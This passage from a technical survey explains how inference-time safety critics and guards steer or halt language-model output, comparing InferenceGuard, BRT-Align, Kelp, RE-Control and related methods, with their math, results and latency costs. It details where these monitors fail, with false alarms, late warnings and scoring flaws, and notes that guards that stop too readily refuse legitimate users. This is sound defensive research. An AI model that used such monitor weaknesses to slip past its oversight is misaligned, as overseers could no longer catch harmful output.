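In the experiments $\gamma$ was 0.99, which changes the opening value only slightly, to −0.092. Over longer distances the discount has more effect. Suppose that every earlier token scores 0.4 and one later token scores −0.1. Applying the recursion backwards, the value $k$ tokens before the failure is

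$$V = 0.4 - 0.5 \times 0.99^k$$

The value is below zero for up to 22 tokens before a mild failure and positive before that. For a severe failure, with a score of −0.4, the value would be below zero for 68 tokens. So even a perfectly trained RL-BRT-Align would give no warning of a mild failure 30 tokens away. Raising $\gamma$ closer to 1 would lengthen the warning.

"Worst" means the worst moment in one continuation, not the worst of several continuations. In the earlier car example, greedy decoding always chooses "call", the more likely next token, so BRT-Align's value would show no danger. If the software sampled tokens instead, a quarter of the answers would continue with "wedge". InferenceGuard's safety head would reflect that risk because its training answers were random samples.

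### What the two versions of BRT-Align show

Karnik and Bansal measured where in an unsafe answer each version first gave a correct warning. RL-BRT-Align warned earlier than Sample-BRT-Align on all five base models. On gpt-oss-20b, its first warning came at token 12 on average, compared with token 29 for Sample-BRT-Align. On the other four models, it came about 3 to 6 tokens earlier. They describe this as anticipating harm 7 to 10 tokens in advance, but their table counts positions from the start of the answer, so it doesn't show how many tokens came between the warning and the offensive words.

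Earlier warnings came with more false alarms. On Llama-2-7B, RL-BRT-Align flagged 98.5 per cent of unsafe answers and 25 per cent of safe ones, while Sample-BRT-Align flagged 96 per cent of unsafe answers and 16 per cent of safe ones. The comparison is unfair to RL-BRT-Align because Karnik and Bansal decided which answers were unsafe from the final score alone. If an answer became offensive and then recovered, as in the table, RL-BRT-Align's warning would count as a mistake, even though it was trained to give that warning.

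The same experiments offer evidence on whether to train a critic on sampled outcomes or by temporal-difference learning. Karnik and Bansal retrained RE-Control's value function with their own safety score as its reward. RE-Control learns each state's value from its estimate for the next state, whereas Sample-BRT-Align labels every state directly with the final score. Under greedy decoding, each state has only one successor, so the correct value under both methods is the final score. Yet on Llama-2-7B, the retrained RE-Control recognised almost none of the unsafe answers, while direct labelling worked well. Passing the final score back one token at a time may have been too unreliable to learn from.

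This is only suggestive, since Karnik and Bansal were testing a competitor and mostly reused the training settings from RL-BRT-Align. RL-BRT-Align also learns from its own next estimates, and it worked. But it started from the trained parameters of Sample-BRT-Align, and Karnik and Bansal gradually increased the weight of the recursive targets over ten epochs. Temporal-difference learning seems to work much better when the critic already makes reasonable forecasts.

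Unsafe examples can also be scarce. Only 2.09 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's answers to the BeaverTails test prompts were offensive, so a critic that labelled everything safe would be right almost 98 per cent of the time. Karnik and Bansal made each unsafe example count 32 times for this model, 16 times for Falcon-7B and twice for the other three. Similar weights would change the meaning of InferenceGuard's threshold. If unsafe rollouts counted double, the ideal output for the prefix with three safe and two unsafe rollouts would fall from 0.6 to 3/7, or 0.43, which is below the threshold of 0.5.

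### Labels for answers, verdicts on prefixes

Most safety datasets have one label for each full answer, but a critic has to judge every prefix of an answer. Whether that is a problem depends on what the critic is supposed to estimate.

Copying an answer's final label to every prefix is correct on average for forecasting harm, provided that the answers are rollouts from the base model. But a streaming guard usually has to decide whether the answer has already become harmful, and the copied labels are wrong for that purpose. A harmful answer may start with "Thank you for your question", and a guard trained to flag those words would also stop many harmless answers. False alarms rose sharply when Wei and colleagues labelled prefixes by copying the final label.

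Li and colleagues, who built the Kelp detector in October 2025, argue that training only on the last token encourages late warnings and leaves the scores in the middle of the answer unconstrained. Those scores matter because a streaming guard stops the answer as soon as one token's score exceeds the threshold. If each token had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 18 per cent of harmless 200-token answers would trigger one. Real scores are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but long answers still give a guard many chances to raise a false alarm.

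Another solution is to label individual tokens. Li and colleagues point to FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompts and answers with token-level labels. But labeling tokens is slow, and the answers in FineHarm come from several models rather than the one a particular guard protects.

Kelp instead gets its timing from an assumption about how harmful answers develop. They start out benign, become harmful at some point, and count as harmful from then on. Li and colleagues express this as a loss with three parts:

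$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} + \lambda_{\text{tv}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{tv}} + \lambda_{\text{mono}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}}$$

The cross-entropy term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}$ applies only to the two ends of the answer. It labels the first ten tokens benign and gives the last ten the label of the whole answer. The total-variation term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{tv}}$ is the average size of the change from one token's score to the next, so it favours long flat stretches. The monotonicity term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}}$ penalises any fall in the harm score. (Li and colleagues describe it this way, although the printed formula would penalise rises unless the score in it stands for safety.)

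Training favours harm scores that rise once over scores that jump up and down. For example, a harmful answer could receive the scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 or 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.9. Both sequences correctly start low and end high, but training penalises the second more because its scores change by 0.73 on average, compared with 0.27 in the first, and because they fall from 0.8 to 0.1.

Moving the rise in the score a few tokens earlier or later doesn't in itself change the loss, as long as it stays between the two labelled ends, so its position has to come from the hidden states. In benign answers both ends have benign labels, so the loss keeps the score low throughout. In harmful answers the score has to rise somewhere, and the loss over all answers is lowest when it rises where the states stop resembling those of benign answers.

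Li and colleagues tested the timing loss with and without Kelp's running memory. The baseline was a small network that read only the last token's state. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for Qwen3-8B's answers to two sets of prompts. "Finished" and "streaming" mean the same as in the comparison with text guards.

| Detector | WildGuard, finished | WildGuard, streaming | S-Eval, finished | S-Eval, streaming |
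|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24.1 | 49.8 | 70.2 | 78.4 |
| Memory only | 84.3 | 50.9 | 89.7 | 90.1 |
| Timing loss only | 66.7 | 41.2 | 88.5 | 85.3 |
| Both (Kelp) | 84.6 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 92.5 |

On the WildGuard prompts, the detector with memory alone judged finished answers well but did poorly at streaming, as expected from Li and colleagues' argument about last-token training. Adding the timing loss raised its streaming score by 32 points. But without the memory, the timing loss made streaming worse, and on S-Eval it added only about two points to a detector that already had the memory. The loss seems to help most when the network retains earlier evidence. The large gain on WildGuard warrants some caution, since Kelp scored far lower when Wei and colleagues ran it on those prompts.

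Kelp's loss labels the first ten tokens of an answer benign, which is wrong if, for example, a user asks for a slur and the model begins with one. In a harmful answer of 15 tokens, the first ten overlap with the last ten, so five tokens get both the benign and harmful labels. The loss also discourages early forecasts by pushing the score at the first token towards zero, whereas a critic like InferenceGuard's should output a high risk there if the prompt nearly always leads to harm. Kelp is therefore better suited to stopping an answer promptly than to choosing between openings.

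### Adding preference pairs

Reward models give each answer a score of its own, but many datasets also record which of two answers people preferred. *Pref-CTRL*, a paper from April 2026, uses both kinds of data to train a critic. It keeps RE-Control's reward regression and adds two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma\big(V(s^{\text{pref}}) - V(s^{\text{rej}})\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \big(V(s^{\text{own}}) - V(s^{\text{pref}})\big)^2$$

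Here $s^{\text{pref}}$ and $s^{\text{rej}}$ are the final hidden states for the preferred and the rejected answer, and $s^{\text{own}}$ is the final hidden state for the base model's own answer. The function $\sigma$ converts a difference in value into a probability. The margin loss is 0.69 if the critic gives the preferred and rejected answers the same value, 0.13 if the preferred answer is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 if it is 2 points behind.

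The margin loss depends only on the difference between values, so adding 100 to every value would leave it unchanged. The regression on rewards is still needed to fix the scale. The second new term, the regulariser, is meant to prevent over-optimisation by keeping the value of the base model's answer close to that of the preferred answer. This can conflict with the regression when the base model writes a bad answer, because the regression gives that answer a low value while the regulariser pulls it up towards the preferred answer's value.

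The results suggest that the new terms work better together than separately. On SHP, a dataset of Reddit comments in which the higher-rated comment counts as preferred, RE-Control with Vicuna-7B had an average reward of −2.652. The margin term alone raised this to −2.612, the regulariser alone lowered it to −2.884, and the two together raised it to −2.454. On HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, one judge model preferred RE-Control's answers to the human reference 85.4 per cent of the time. This share fell to 82.5 per cent with the margin term alone and was 85.6 per cent with both terms.

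The test most relevant to safety used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, which the critic had not trained on. The new method beat RE-Control by two percentage points in all four comparisons. With 1,000 test prompts, each percentage has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.5 points, so no single gain is convincing, although all four favor the new method. The judges rated harmlessness together with helpfulness and detail.

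Preference pairs do not solve the problem of judging prefixes. Both new terms apply only to final states, so any effect they have on the critic's predictions at earlier tokens has to pass backwards through the regression. Preferences also don't necessarily concern harm, since a Reddit user may prefer a comment because it is funnier. To train a safety critic, a developer would need pairs in which people had compared how harmful the two answers were.

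### Training on unsteered answers

InferenceGuard's critic learns from answers that the base model wrote without steering, but it is used to evaluate text that the software is steering. Both the prefix and the text that follows it therefore differ from the training data.

What comes after is usually safer than the critic predicts. Take again the prefix from which two in five rollouts overspend. If the software sampled four complete continuations and could reliably recognise a safe one, it would find at least one with probability

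$$1 - 0.4^4 = 0.974$$

The critic's estimate of 0.6 is right for the base model but much too low for the steered system. This error makes the system more cautious than it needs to be, which can make its answers less helpful. The software may reject an informative opening because answers that start that way often become harmful without steering, even though a later choice could have kept this one safe.

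The prefixes differ too, because choosing between many candidates favours those that the critic has overrated. Suppose the software samples 128 blocks, each with a true probability of 0.4 of staying within budget. If the critic's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.1, about 20 blocks will score above 0.5. The software then chooses from those 20, all of which the critic has overrated.

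Ji and colleagues note that InferenceGuard samples every block from the base model, which keeps the text statistically close to what that model would write anyway. This should limit the mismatch between the critic's training text and the text it judges in ordinary use. It helps less on difficult prompts, where the software may find no acceptable block. The software then samples again and suppresses the tokens it has already tried at each position, so the base model produces less likely words. One printed answer from Alpaca-7B contains the phrase "this type conversation might have dangerous implications towards reality". The answer is safe, but the critic probably saw little text like it in training, and its judgement matters most on these prompts.

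Kelp has less of a problem because it can stop an answer, and the text up to that point is what the base model would have written anyway. Its training data still has to resemble the base model's writing. When Li and colleagues trained Kelp for one model on other models' answers, it usually performed slightly worse than when trained on the model's own. For Qwen3-8B, answers from the larger Qwen3-14B worked nearly as well as its own, while answers from Llama-3.1-8B worked noticeably worse, especially for streaming. Li and colleagues suggest that differences in how the models phrase refusals and split words into tokens change how evidence of harm builds up over an answer.

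One remedy for steered systems is to generate new answers with steering switched on, score them and retrain the critic on them. The retrained critic would steer differently, which would slightly change the text, so one round might not be enough. Each round would also be slower than the original training, because steering would slow the generation of every new answer.

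## How does the critic's score change what the model writes?

A critic only produces numbers, so the software running the model has to act on them. It can sample several continuations and keep the ones with the best scores, change the probabilities of the next token, edit the hidden state before the model picks a token, or stop and go back to an earlier point. These approaches differ in how often they run the critic, whether they need its gradient, and what they can do once an answer has started to go wrong.

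### Choosing among sampled blocks

InferenceGuard builds an answer in blocks of 32 tokens, up to a limit of 128 tokens. In Ji and colleagues' main experiments, the base model first samples 128 candidate blocks after the prompt. At the end of each block, the software converts the critic's outputs into a score for each candidate and keeps the best quarter. The base model then samples 128 new blocks, about four for each of the 32 candidates kept, and the cycle repeats until the answers are complete. The software returns the answer with the best final score.

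For an unfinished answer, the score is

$$E = \begin{cases} \hat{c} & \text{if } \hat{p} > 0.5 \\ n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the safety head's estimate of the probability that the answer will end within budget, $\hat{c}$ is the task head's estimate of the final task cost, and $n$ is a large penalty. A finished answer receives its actual task cost if some budget remains, and $n$ otherwise.

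These scores are costs, so lower is better. But Ji and colleagues describe keeping the "highest scores", and their pseudocode accepts a round of candidates if any score is above zero. Both rules would make sense for rewards, but with costs they would favour the blocks that received the penalty.

Take the user who wants to open a car without its key, and suppose the penalty is 100. The base model samples four blocks, and the software will keep one:

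| Block | Probability of staying within budget | Predicted task cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a breakdown service | 0.93 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| Begins to explain how to wedge the door | 0.45 | −9.0 | 100 |
| Describes how locksmiths open cars | 0.55 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| Declines to help | 0.99 | −3.0 | −3.0 |

The instructions for wedging the door have the lowest predicted cost, so the critic rates them the most helpful. They still rank last because their chance of staying within budget, 0.45, is below the threshold. The locksmith block ranks first, although its chance is only ten points higher.

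The combined value from Ji and colleagues' theory would rank declining first, at −2.0, followed by the breakdown service at 1.4 and the locksmith block at 0.55 × (−7.5) + 0.45 × 100 = 40.9. With a penalty of 10 instead of 100, the breakdown service would come first. The actual scoring rule picks the locksmith block in both cases because it ignores every difference in risk above the threshold. Developers can change the penalty $n$ without retraining the critic, but under this rule the change doesn't affect the ranking as long as $n$ is larger than every predicted cost. To make the system more cautious, a developer would have to raise the threshold.

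If all 128 candidates receive the penalty, the software lowers the logits of the tokens in the failed blocks at the positions where they appeared, then samples the block again. All candidates share one table of failed tokens, so a token that failed in fifth position after one prefix also becomes unavailable in fifth position after all the others. This forces variety but can remove useful words. For example, if some failed blocks opened with "I", the next attempt cannot open with "I'm sorry".

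The experiments allowed two rounds per block. If the second round also fails, the algorithm continues with the penalised candidates, so InferenceGuard always returns an answer, even if it is unsafe. It retries only if every candidate fails. If only one passes, the software still keeps 32 candidates, and the other 31 all have the same penalty.

If the cost model can score unfinished text, the software can check the remaining budget directly and use the reward model to rate how helpful the text is so far. This version of InferenceGuard needs no critic, but it rejects a block only after the budget has run out. It would accept "The quickest way in is to" no matter how the base model was likely to continue. Ji and colleagues also give a combined rule, which requires some budget to remain and the safety head's output to be above 0.5. Under this rule, the score is the task cost of the text so far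 plus a multiple of the task head's forecast.

For a full-length answer without retries, the base model generates 128 × 128 = 16,384 tokens. The critic runs 384 times, once for each candidate at the end of the first three blocks, and the software scores the finished answers by their actual costs. This approach needs no gradients and little extra computation to obtain the critic's input. The base model already computes the hidden states while writing the candidates, so only the last token of each block still has to pass through it.

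Ji and colleagues adapted their search partly from *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023). The method in that paper keeps only the best block each time, and its critic is a separate small language model that reads text. It matched the reward of Best-of-N with up to ten times fewer samples. For example, picking the best of four options for each block of a four-block answer takes as many tokens as writing four complete answers. If the quality of each block were independent of the others, the result would be as good as the best of 4⁴ = 256 complete answers. Real blocks depend on each other, so the gain is smaller.

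*Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search, a more elaborate search that repeatedly extends the most promising branches instead of keeping a fixed number of them. The method also has the advantage of using an existing critic, the value model that PPO, an algorithm often used for RLHF, trains alongside the language model. This value model can score unfinished answers.

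### Changing the odds of the next token

Block selection acts only at the end of each block. To steer every token, the software can change the probabilities it samples from. Mudgal and colleagues derive the new probabilities that best balance raising the reward against staying close to the base model.

Let $p(y)$ be the base model's probability for the next token $y$, and let $V(y)$ be the expected reward if $y$ comes next and the base model writes the rest. The new probabilities $\pi(y)$ should maximise

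$$\lambda \sum_y \pi(y)\, V(y) \;-\; \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

The first sum is the expected reward, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much $\pi$ differs from $p$. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

To find the maximum, define another set of probabilities, $q(y) = p(y)\,e^{\lambda V(y)}/Z$, where $Z$ is the number that makes them add up to 1. Substituting $q$ into the expression above turns it into

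$$\ln Z - \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $q$, which can't be negative, so the whole expression is largest when $\pi = q$:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{\lambda V(y)}}{Z}$$

The software multiplies each token's base probability by $\exp(\lambda V(y))$, which is equivalent to adding $\lambda V(y)$ to the token's logit. If $V$ measures harm instead of reward, the software subtracts $\lambda V(y)$.

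In the earlier car example, "call" had probability 0.75 and an expected harm of 0, while "wedge" had probability 0.25 and an expected harm of 0.8. With $\lambda = 1$, the weight of "wedge" becomes 0.25 × $e^{-0.8}$ = 0.112, and its probability falls to 13 per cent. With $\lambda = 5$, it falls to 0.6 per cent. The probability never reaches zero, however large $\lambda$ is, so this rule cannot exclude a token the way InferenceGuard's threshold excludes a block.

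The rule is optimal only for one token at a time, because $V$ assumes that the base model writes the rest without steering. Mudgal and colleagues point out that this one-token problem is more restrictive than the one RLHF solves for complete answers.

KL divergence can also show how strongly block selection changes the text. Ji and colleagues argue that InferenceGuard stays close to the base model because it samples its blocks from that model, and they cite Mudgal and colleagues in support. When the software keeps the best of $K$ blocks, however, each block can add up to

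$$\ln K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

to the divergence. For the best of four over four blocks, the limit is 2.5. For the best of 128, it is 15.4. Mudgal and colleagues concentrated on values below 10 because steered models showed clear signs of overfitting beyond that. The formula doesn't apply exactly to InferenceGuard, which keeps 32 candidates instead of one, and the real divergence may be well below the limit. But sampling from the base model is not enough to keep the divergence small if the software then selects very strictly.

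The reweighting rule is harder to use with a latent critic because the rule requires a value for every possible next token, and the current hidden state represents only the text so far. The base model has to process a candidate token to produce the hidden state that would follow it. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so applying the rule exactly would take about 128,000 additional forward passes for each token of the answer.

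One solution is to consider only the most likely tokens. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, ARGS, an earlier method that adds a reward model's score to the token probabilities, considered 20 candidates per token. A system with a latent critic could process 20 candidates as a batch, all using the same cache. The critic would then run 2,560 times for an answer of 128 tokens. The next step would reuse the base model's computation for the chosen token, so only the computation for the other 19 would be wasted. But if all 20 candidates lead to harm, changing their relative probabilities cannot help much.

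Another solution is a critic that predicts a value for every token in the vocabulary from the current hidden state, as the base model's final matrix produces a logit for every token. This critic would run once per generated token, as Mudgal and colleagues' text critic does, and need no extra passes through the base model. But for Llama-3.1-8B, a full matrix from the 4,096-number hidden state to the vocabulary would have about 525 million parameters. It would also be hard to train because each sampled answer contains only one token at each position. The critic would get no direct evidence about the other tokens and would have to generalise from similar tokens in similar contexts.

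Some text critics also predict a reward for each token. *Pref-CTRL* mentions two methods that use such reward models, GenARM and PARM. *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*, a University of Waterloo thesis, argues that guiding generation by rewards is stable only with carefully designed token-level reward models. A model trained to score complete answers may therefore be a poor guide to the next token, even if it scores complete answers well.

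None of these versions needs gradients during generation. InferenceGuard avoids the problem of unprocessed tokens because its critic scores each block after the base model has written it.

### Editing the hidden state

RE-Control also avoids scoring candidate tokens, because it uses the critic's gradient to edit the current hidden state. Kong and colleagues look for edits $u_t$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \sum_t \lVert u_t \rVert^2$$

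where $R$ is the reward for the complete answer. The second term discourages large edits, which could damage the quality of the text. In practice, the software starts each token with $u = 0$ and repeats the update

$$u \leftarrow u + \alpha \nabla V(s + u)$$

Here $s$ is the hidden state and $\alpha$ is the step size. Kong and colleagues keep the edits small with a small step size and a limited number of steps, rather than with an explicit penalty in the update.

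The software runs the critic and computes its gradient at every step of every token. Ji and colleagues used 30 steps per token when they reran RE-Control, or 3,840 gradient calculations for a 128-token answer. *Pref-CTRL* uses 100 steps, which would be 12,800. Each calculation takes little compute because the gradient passes only through the critic's two or three layers, not through the base model.

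In tests of *Pref-CTRL* with an 8-billion-parameter model, the average reward peaked at a step size of 0.5 and at 100 steps, and it fell when either was larger. The paper describes the rewards as fairly stable near the peak but lists the need for careful tuning as a limitation.

Kong and colleagues edit only the last layer's state, so the effect is easy to calculate. If $W$ is the final matrix and $w_y$ is its row for token $y$, an edit $u$ adds $w_y \cdot u$ to that token's logit. This multiplies the token's probability by $e^{w_y \cdot u}$, before rescaling. RE-Control therefore changes probabilities in the same way as Controlled Decoding, with $w_y \cdot u$ in place of $\lambda V(y)$. For example, if an edit adds 0.5 to the logit of "call" and subtracts 0.5 from that of "wedge", the probability of "wedge" falls from 25 to 11 per cent.

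Controlled Decoding adjusts each token's probability using a prediction of what will happen after that token. RE-Control makes a token more likely if its row of $W$ points in a similar direction to the critic's gradient. This takes much less computation because the base model doesn't have to process any candidate tokens, but the critic never scores the states those tokens would lead to. If the row for "wedge" happened to point in a favourable direction, the edit would make "wedge" more likely even if the next state had a very poor score.

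An edit to the last layer's output also doesn't enter the key-value cache, so it can influence the rest of the answer only by changing which token the model chooses now. Kong and colleagues suggest that editing the cached keys and values as well, as Dathathri and colleagues did with GPT-2 in 2019, should improve the results.

Karnik and Bansal designed BRT-Align to leave most of the text alone. Their rule, a least-restrictive filter from control engineering, is

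$$u = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } V(z) > \alpha \\ \arg\max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le R} V(z + \epsilon) & \text{if } V(z) \le \alpha \end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is the hidden state, $V(z)$ is its predicted safety value, $R$ is the maximum length of an edit, and $\alpha$ is now the threshold for editing, not a step size. With a threshold of 0.1 and values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05 at three successive tokens, the filter would edit only the third state.

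BRT-Align must run its critic at every token to decide whether to act, but it searches for an edit only at the tokens that need one. The search could be done without gradients, by trying many random edits and keeping the best, and Karnik and Bansal do describe $\epsilon$ as sampled from the permitted region. But this would be inefficient, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular to the gradient. If the value changes roughly in proportion to the size of an edit, the best of 1,000 random edits would improve it only about a twentieth as much as an edit of the same length along the gradient.

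BRT-Align's edits can also last longer than RE-Control's because BRT-Align makes them at layer 20. In Llama-2-7B, 12 more layers then process the edited state and store keys and values computed from it. The edit can therefore affect later tokens even if it doesn't change the next one. This helps if the edit makes the answer safer, but a mistaken edit will persist too.

### How much should an edit be allowed to change?

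RE-Control and BRT-Align both limit the length of an edit, but length is a poor measure of how much the edit changes the text. An edit that raises every logit by 0.5 has no effect, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Another edit of the same length might reverse the order of the two most likely words.

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, propose limiting the change in the token probabilities instead. Their method, MISVO, also adds vectors to the last hidden state. For small edits, the KL divergence between the new and old probabilities is approximately

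$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, u^\top F u, \qquad F = W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)W$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information. The expression is half the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its original probability. Adding the same amount to every logit gives zero variance and therefore no penalty.

The earlier edit adds 0.5 to "call" and subtracts 0.5 from "wedge". With original probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the variance is 0.1875 and the penalty is 0.094, compared with a true divergence of 0.063. If the original probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the same edit would have a penalty of only 0.005. The method therefore allows larger edits where the base model is nearly certain of the next word and the edit would barely change the text.

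The gap between 0.094 and 0.063 shows that the approximation is already rough for this edit. Entesari and colleagues prove that the approximation becomes accurate as edits get smaller, but they note that their proof doesn't cover large edits or errors that build up over many updates.

MISVO uses an external evaluator instead of a critic. It keeps one steering vector for each position in the answer and samples several complete answers with the current vectors. The evaluator gives each answer a reward, which MISVO compares with the average reward of the others. It then adjusts the vectors to make the tokens of the better answers more likely and those of the worse ones less likely. This requires calculations with the final matrix but no gradients through the rest of the base model. After several rounds, MISVO returns the best answer it has found. It achieved the highest average reward in six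 of seven tests, which covered human preferences and code generation.

Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, use neither the critic nor gradients. Their software adds random noise to the last hidden states, generates a set of complete answers and averages the noise, giving more weight to the noise behind answers with higher rewards. The next round starts from this average. If two answers in the first round had rewards of 1 and 2, their weights could be 0.27 and 0.73, depending on a temperature setting. Kanai and colleagues report higher rewards than RE-Control and note that their method needs no training data, whereas RE-Control used 349,000 prompts from the SHP dataset to train its value function.

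Both methods learn only from finished answers, so the system must write many complete answers before it can return one. With a trained critic, the system can correct an answer while the model is still writing it. A latent critic could also be combined with MISVO's penalty. The critic would supply the direction of an edit, and the penalty would limit its size, with $F$ calculated from the current token probabilities.

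### Stopping, going back and refusing

The simplest response to a bad score is to stop generating. Karnik and Bansal suggest using BRT-Align's critic as a monitor that halts generation, or passes the answer to a person, when the safety value falls to zero or below. The critic runs once per token and needs no gradients. If the value function were exact and the base model always chose the most likely token, a value of zero or below would mean that harmful text was certain to follow without intervention, so stopping would never interrupt a harmless answer. A trained critic only estimates the value, so it will sometimes stop answers that would have been harmless.

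Steering along a single path can also leave the model with no useful options. Ji and colleagues tried adding InferenceGuard's running safety budget to ARGS and RE-Control but found it ineffective. They explain that the remaining budget has no influence until it becomes negative, and that such methods cannot recover after that because they write one token at a time.

While the balance is positive, the adjusted task cost depends only on helpfulness, whether the balance is 9 or 0.5. Once the balance reaches zero, every continuation receives the same penalty, and no later text can restore it. After that, the scores can't be used to tell an answer that is slightly over budget from one that is getting much worse.

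When a method scores candidate tokens, the balance can affect its choice just before the budget runs out. Suppose the balance is 0.5 and the candidates have safety costs of 0.2 and 1. The second would exhaust the budget and receive the penalty, so the method would choose the first, leaving a balance of 0.3. But the method checks only one token ahead. If the answer is already halfway through a set of dangerous instructions, every sensible next token may have a safety cost above 0.3.

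The difficulty comes mainly from following one path without a forecast, and less from working one token at a time. A token-by-token method that used InferenceGuard's safety head could respond earlier, because the predicted probability of staying within budget should fall well before the budget is gone. InferenceGuard also keeps 32 partial answers, each with its own balance, so it can abandon some and continue with others. It can still get stuck because it retries only the current block and never returns to an earlier one. If all 32 answers had a balance of 1 and every possible next block would lower it by at least 2, sampling again would not help.

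Rolling back solves this problem. The software deletes the most recent tokens and their cache entries, restores the balance to its earlier level, and lets the model continue from there. Since the deleted text is no longer part of the answer, its harm no longer counts against the budget.

However, a user may already have read the deleted words. In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues combine a guard model that monitors generation with a rollback mechanism that uses a buffer to hold back the newest tokens until the system has checked them. With a 32-token buffer, the system could delete up to 32 tokens without the user noticing, but every word would appear 32 tokens late.

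After a rollback, the next attempt has to differ from the last. With greedy decoding, the model would produce the same text from the same point, so the software has to sample, suppress the failed tokens, edit the hidden state or add an instruction. *CARE* follows its rollback with what Hu and colleagues call an introspection-based intervention.

How far back the software should go depends on where the trouble started. If 40 per cent of continuations from some point exceed the budget, three independent attempts will all fail only about 6 per cent of the time, so it can retry from there. If 95 per cent exceed it, ten attempts will all fail about 60 per cent of the time, so the software should return to an earlier point. If the prompt itself nearly always leads to harm, there is no earlier point, and the software should refuse. It can discard the text in the buffer and show a fixed refusal,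 or insert the first few words of a refusal and let the base model finish it.

A system that stops or refuses too readily will fail users with legitimate questions. In *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, Tan, Dong and colleagues write that earlier defences often reject harmless content, and they propose accumulating risk over the whole sequence. An answer about medicine safety could then include one alarming sentence about overdoses without being stopped for a single high score. But one sentence can be enough to cause harm, for example by giving a dangerous dose, and a system that waits for risk to accumulate may respond too late.

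## How large should the critic be, and how much delay does it add?

A critic that reads hidden states can be small enough to add only about one per cent to the time a language model takes to generate each token. The long waits in some critic-guided systems come mainly from generating many candidate answers. In tests by Ji and colleagues, InferenceGuard took between 39 and 71 seconds per answer, while the same base models without steering took just over one second. Switching the critic on added 6 seconds for one model and nothing for the other.

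### From a linear probe to a second language model

To run a simple network on one input, a GPU fetches every weight from memory and uses it in one multiplication and one addition. A network with $P$ weights therefore needs about $2P$ operations and, at the common size of two bytes per weight, reads about $2P$ bytes. The table gives estimates on this basis for a base model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers. The last column shows how long a V100, the NVIDIA GPU that Ji and colleagues used, would take to read the weights at its peak speed of about 900 GB per second.

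| Critic | Weights | Operations per call | Memory read per call | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4,097 | 8,200 | 8 KB | 0.00001 ms |
| Two-layer network, width 4,096 | 34 million | 67 million | 67 MB | 0.07 ms |
| BRT-Align's value function | 68 million | 136 million | 136 MB | 0.15 ms |
| InferenceGuard's critic | 0.7 billion | 1.4 billion | 1.4 GB | 1.6 ms |
| Separate text critic | 7 billion | 14 billion | 14 GB | 16 ms |

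The network in Karnik and Bansal's BRT-Align has hidden layers of 16,384 and 64 units, which works out to 68 million weights. The InferenceGuard row is a minimum, because InferenceGuard's critic also has to process the key-value cache. The text critic's row is calculated as if the critic keeps its own cache and reads one new token per call.

The critic's arithmetic takes much less time than reading its weights from memory. At its peak, a V100 performs about 125 trillion half-precision operations per second, or 139 for every byte it reads from memory. A network processing a single text needs one operation per byte. For the 7-billion-parameter critic, the arithmetic would take about 0.1 milliseconds and reading the weights about 16, so the GPU's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

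Servers use this idle capacity by batching, or processing several texts together. The GPU fetches each weight once and applies it to every text in the batch, so 50 texts take little longer than one. On these figures, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only above about 139 texts. Batching doesn't reduce reads of the key-value caches, because each text has its own.

A 7-billion-parameter base model also needs at least 16 milliseconds per token on this GPU. A critic that runs at every token therefore increases generation time by roughly the ratio of its size to the base model's: 0.5 per cent for the two-layer network, 1 per cent for BRT-Align's value function, 10 per cent for InferenceGuard's critic and 100 per cent for the text critic. If InferenceGuard's critic runs only once per block of 32 tokens, it adds 0.3 per cent. These estimates are too low for very small networks, because starting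 any operation on a GPU takes several microseconds, hundreds of times longer than reading a linear probe's weights.

At the size of InferenceGuard's critic, a latent critic has little advantage over a small text guard such as HaloGuard 2.0. To check a new block of 32 tokens, the text guard would read 1.6 GB of weights in about 1.8 milliseconds, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for InferenceGuard's critic. The text guard would do far more arithmetic because it has to process all 32 tokens, but for a single answer the arithmetic would take less time than reading the weights. The gap widens when the system scores 128 candidates together. The text guard would need about 50 milliseconds of arithmetic per block, and the latent critic perhaps 2 milliseconds. Neither delay matters much in a search that lasts 39 seconds.

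### Where InferenceGuard's time goes

Ji and colleagues report the following average times per answer, in seconds. Beam search here is InferenceGuard's block-by-block search without second attempts at failed blocks. "With budget" means the method tracked the running safety budget.

| Method | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| RE-Control | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Beam search with budget, 128 candidates | 39 | 39 |
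| InferenceGuard without critic, 128 candidates | 65 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard with critic, 128 candidates | 71 | 39 |
| Best-of-N with budget, 200 candidates | 58 | 58 |
| ARGS, 20 candidates per token | 82 | 94 |

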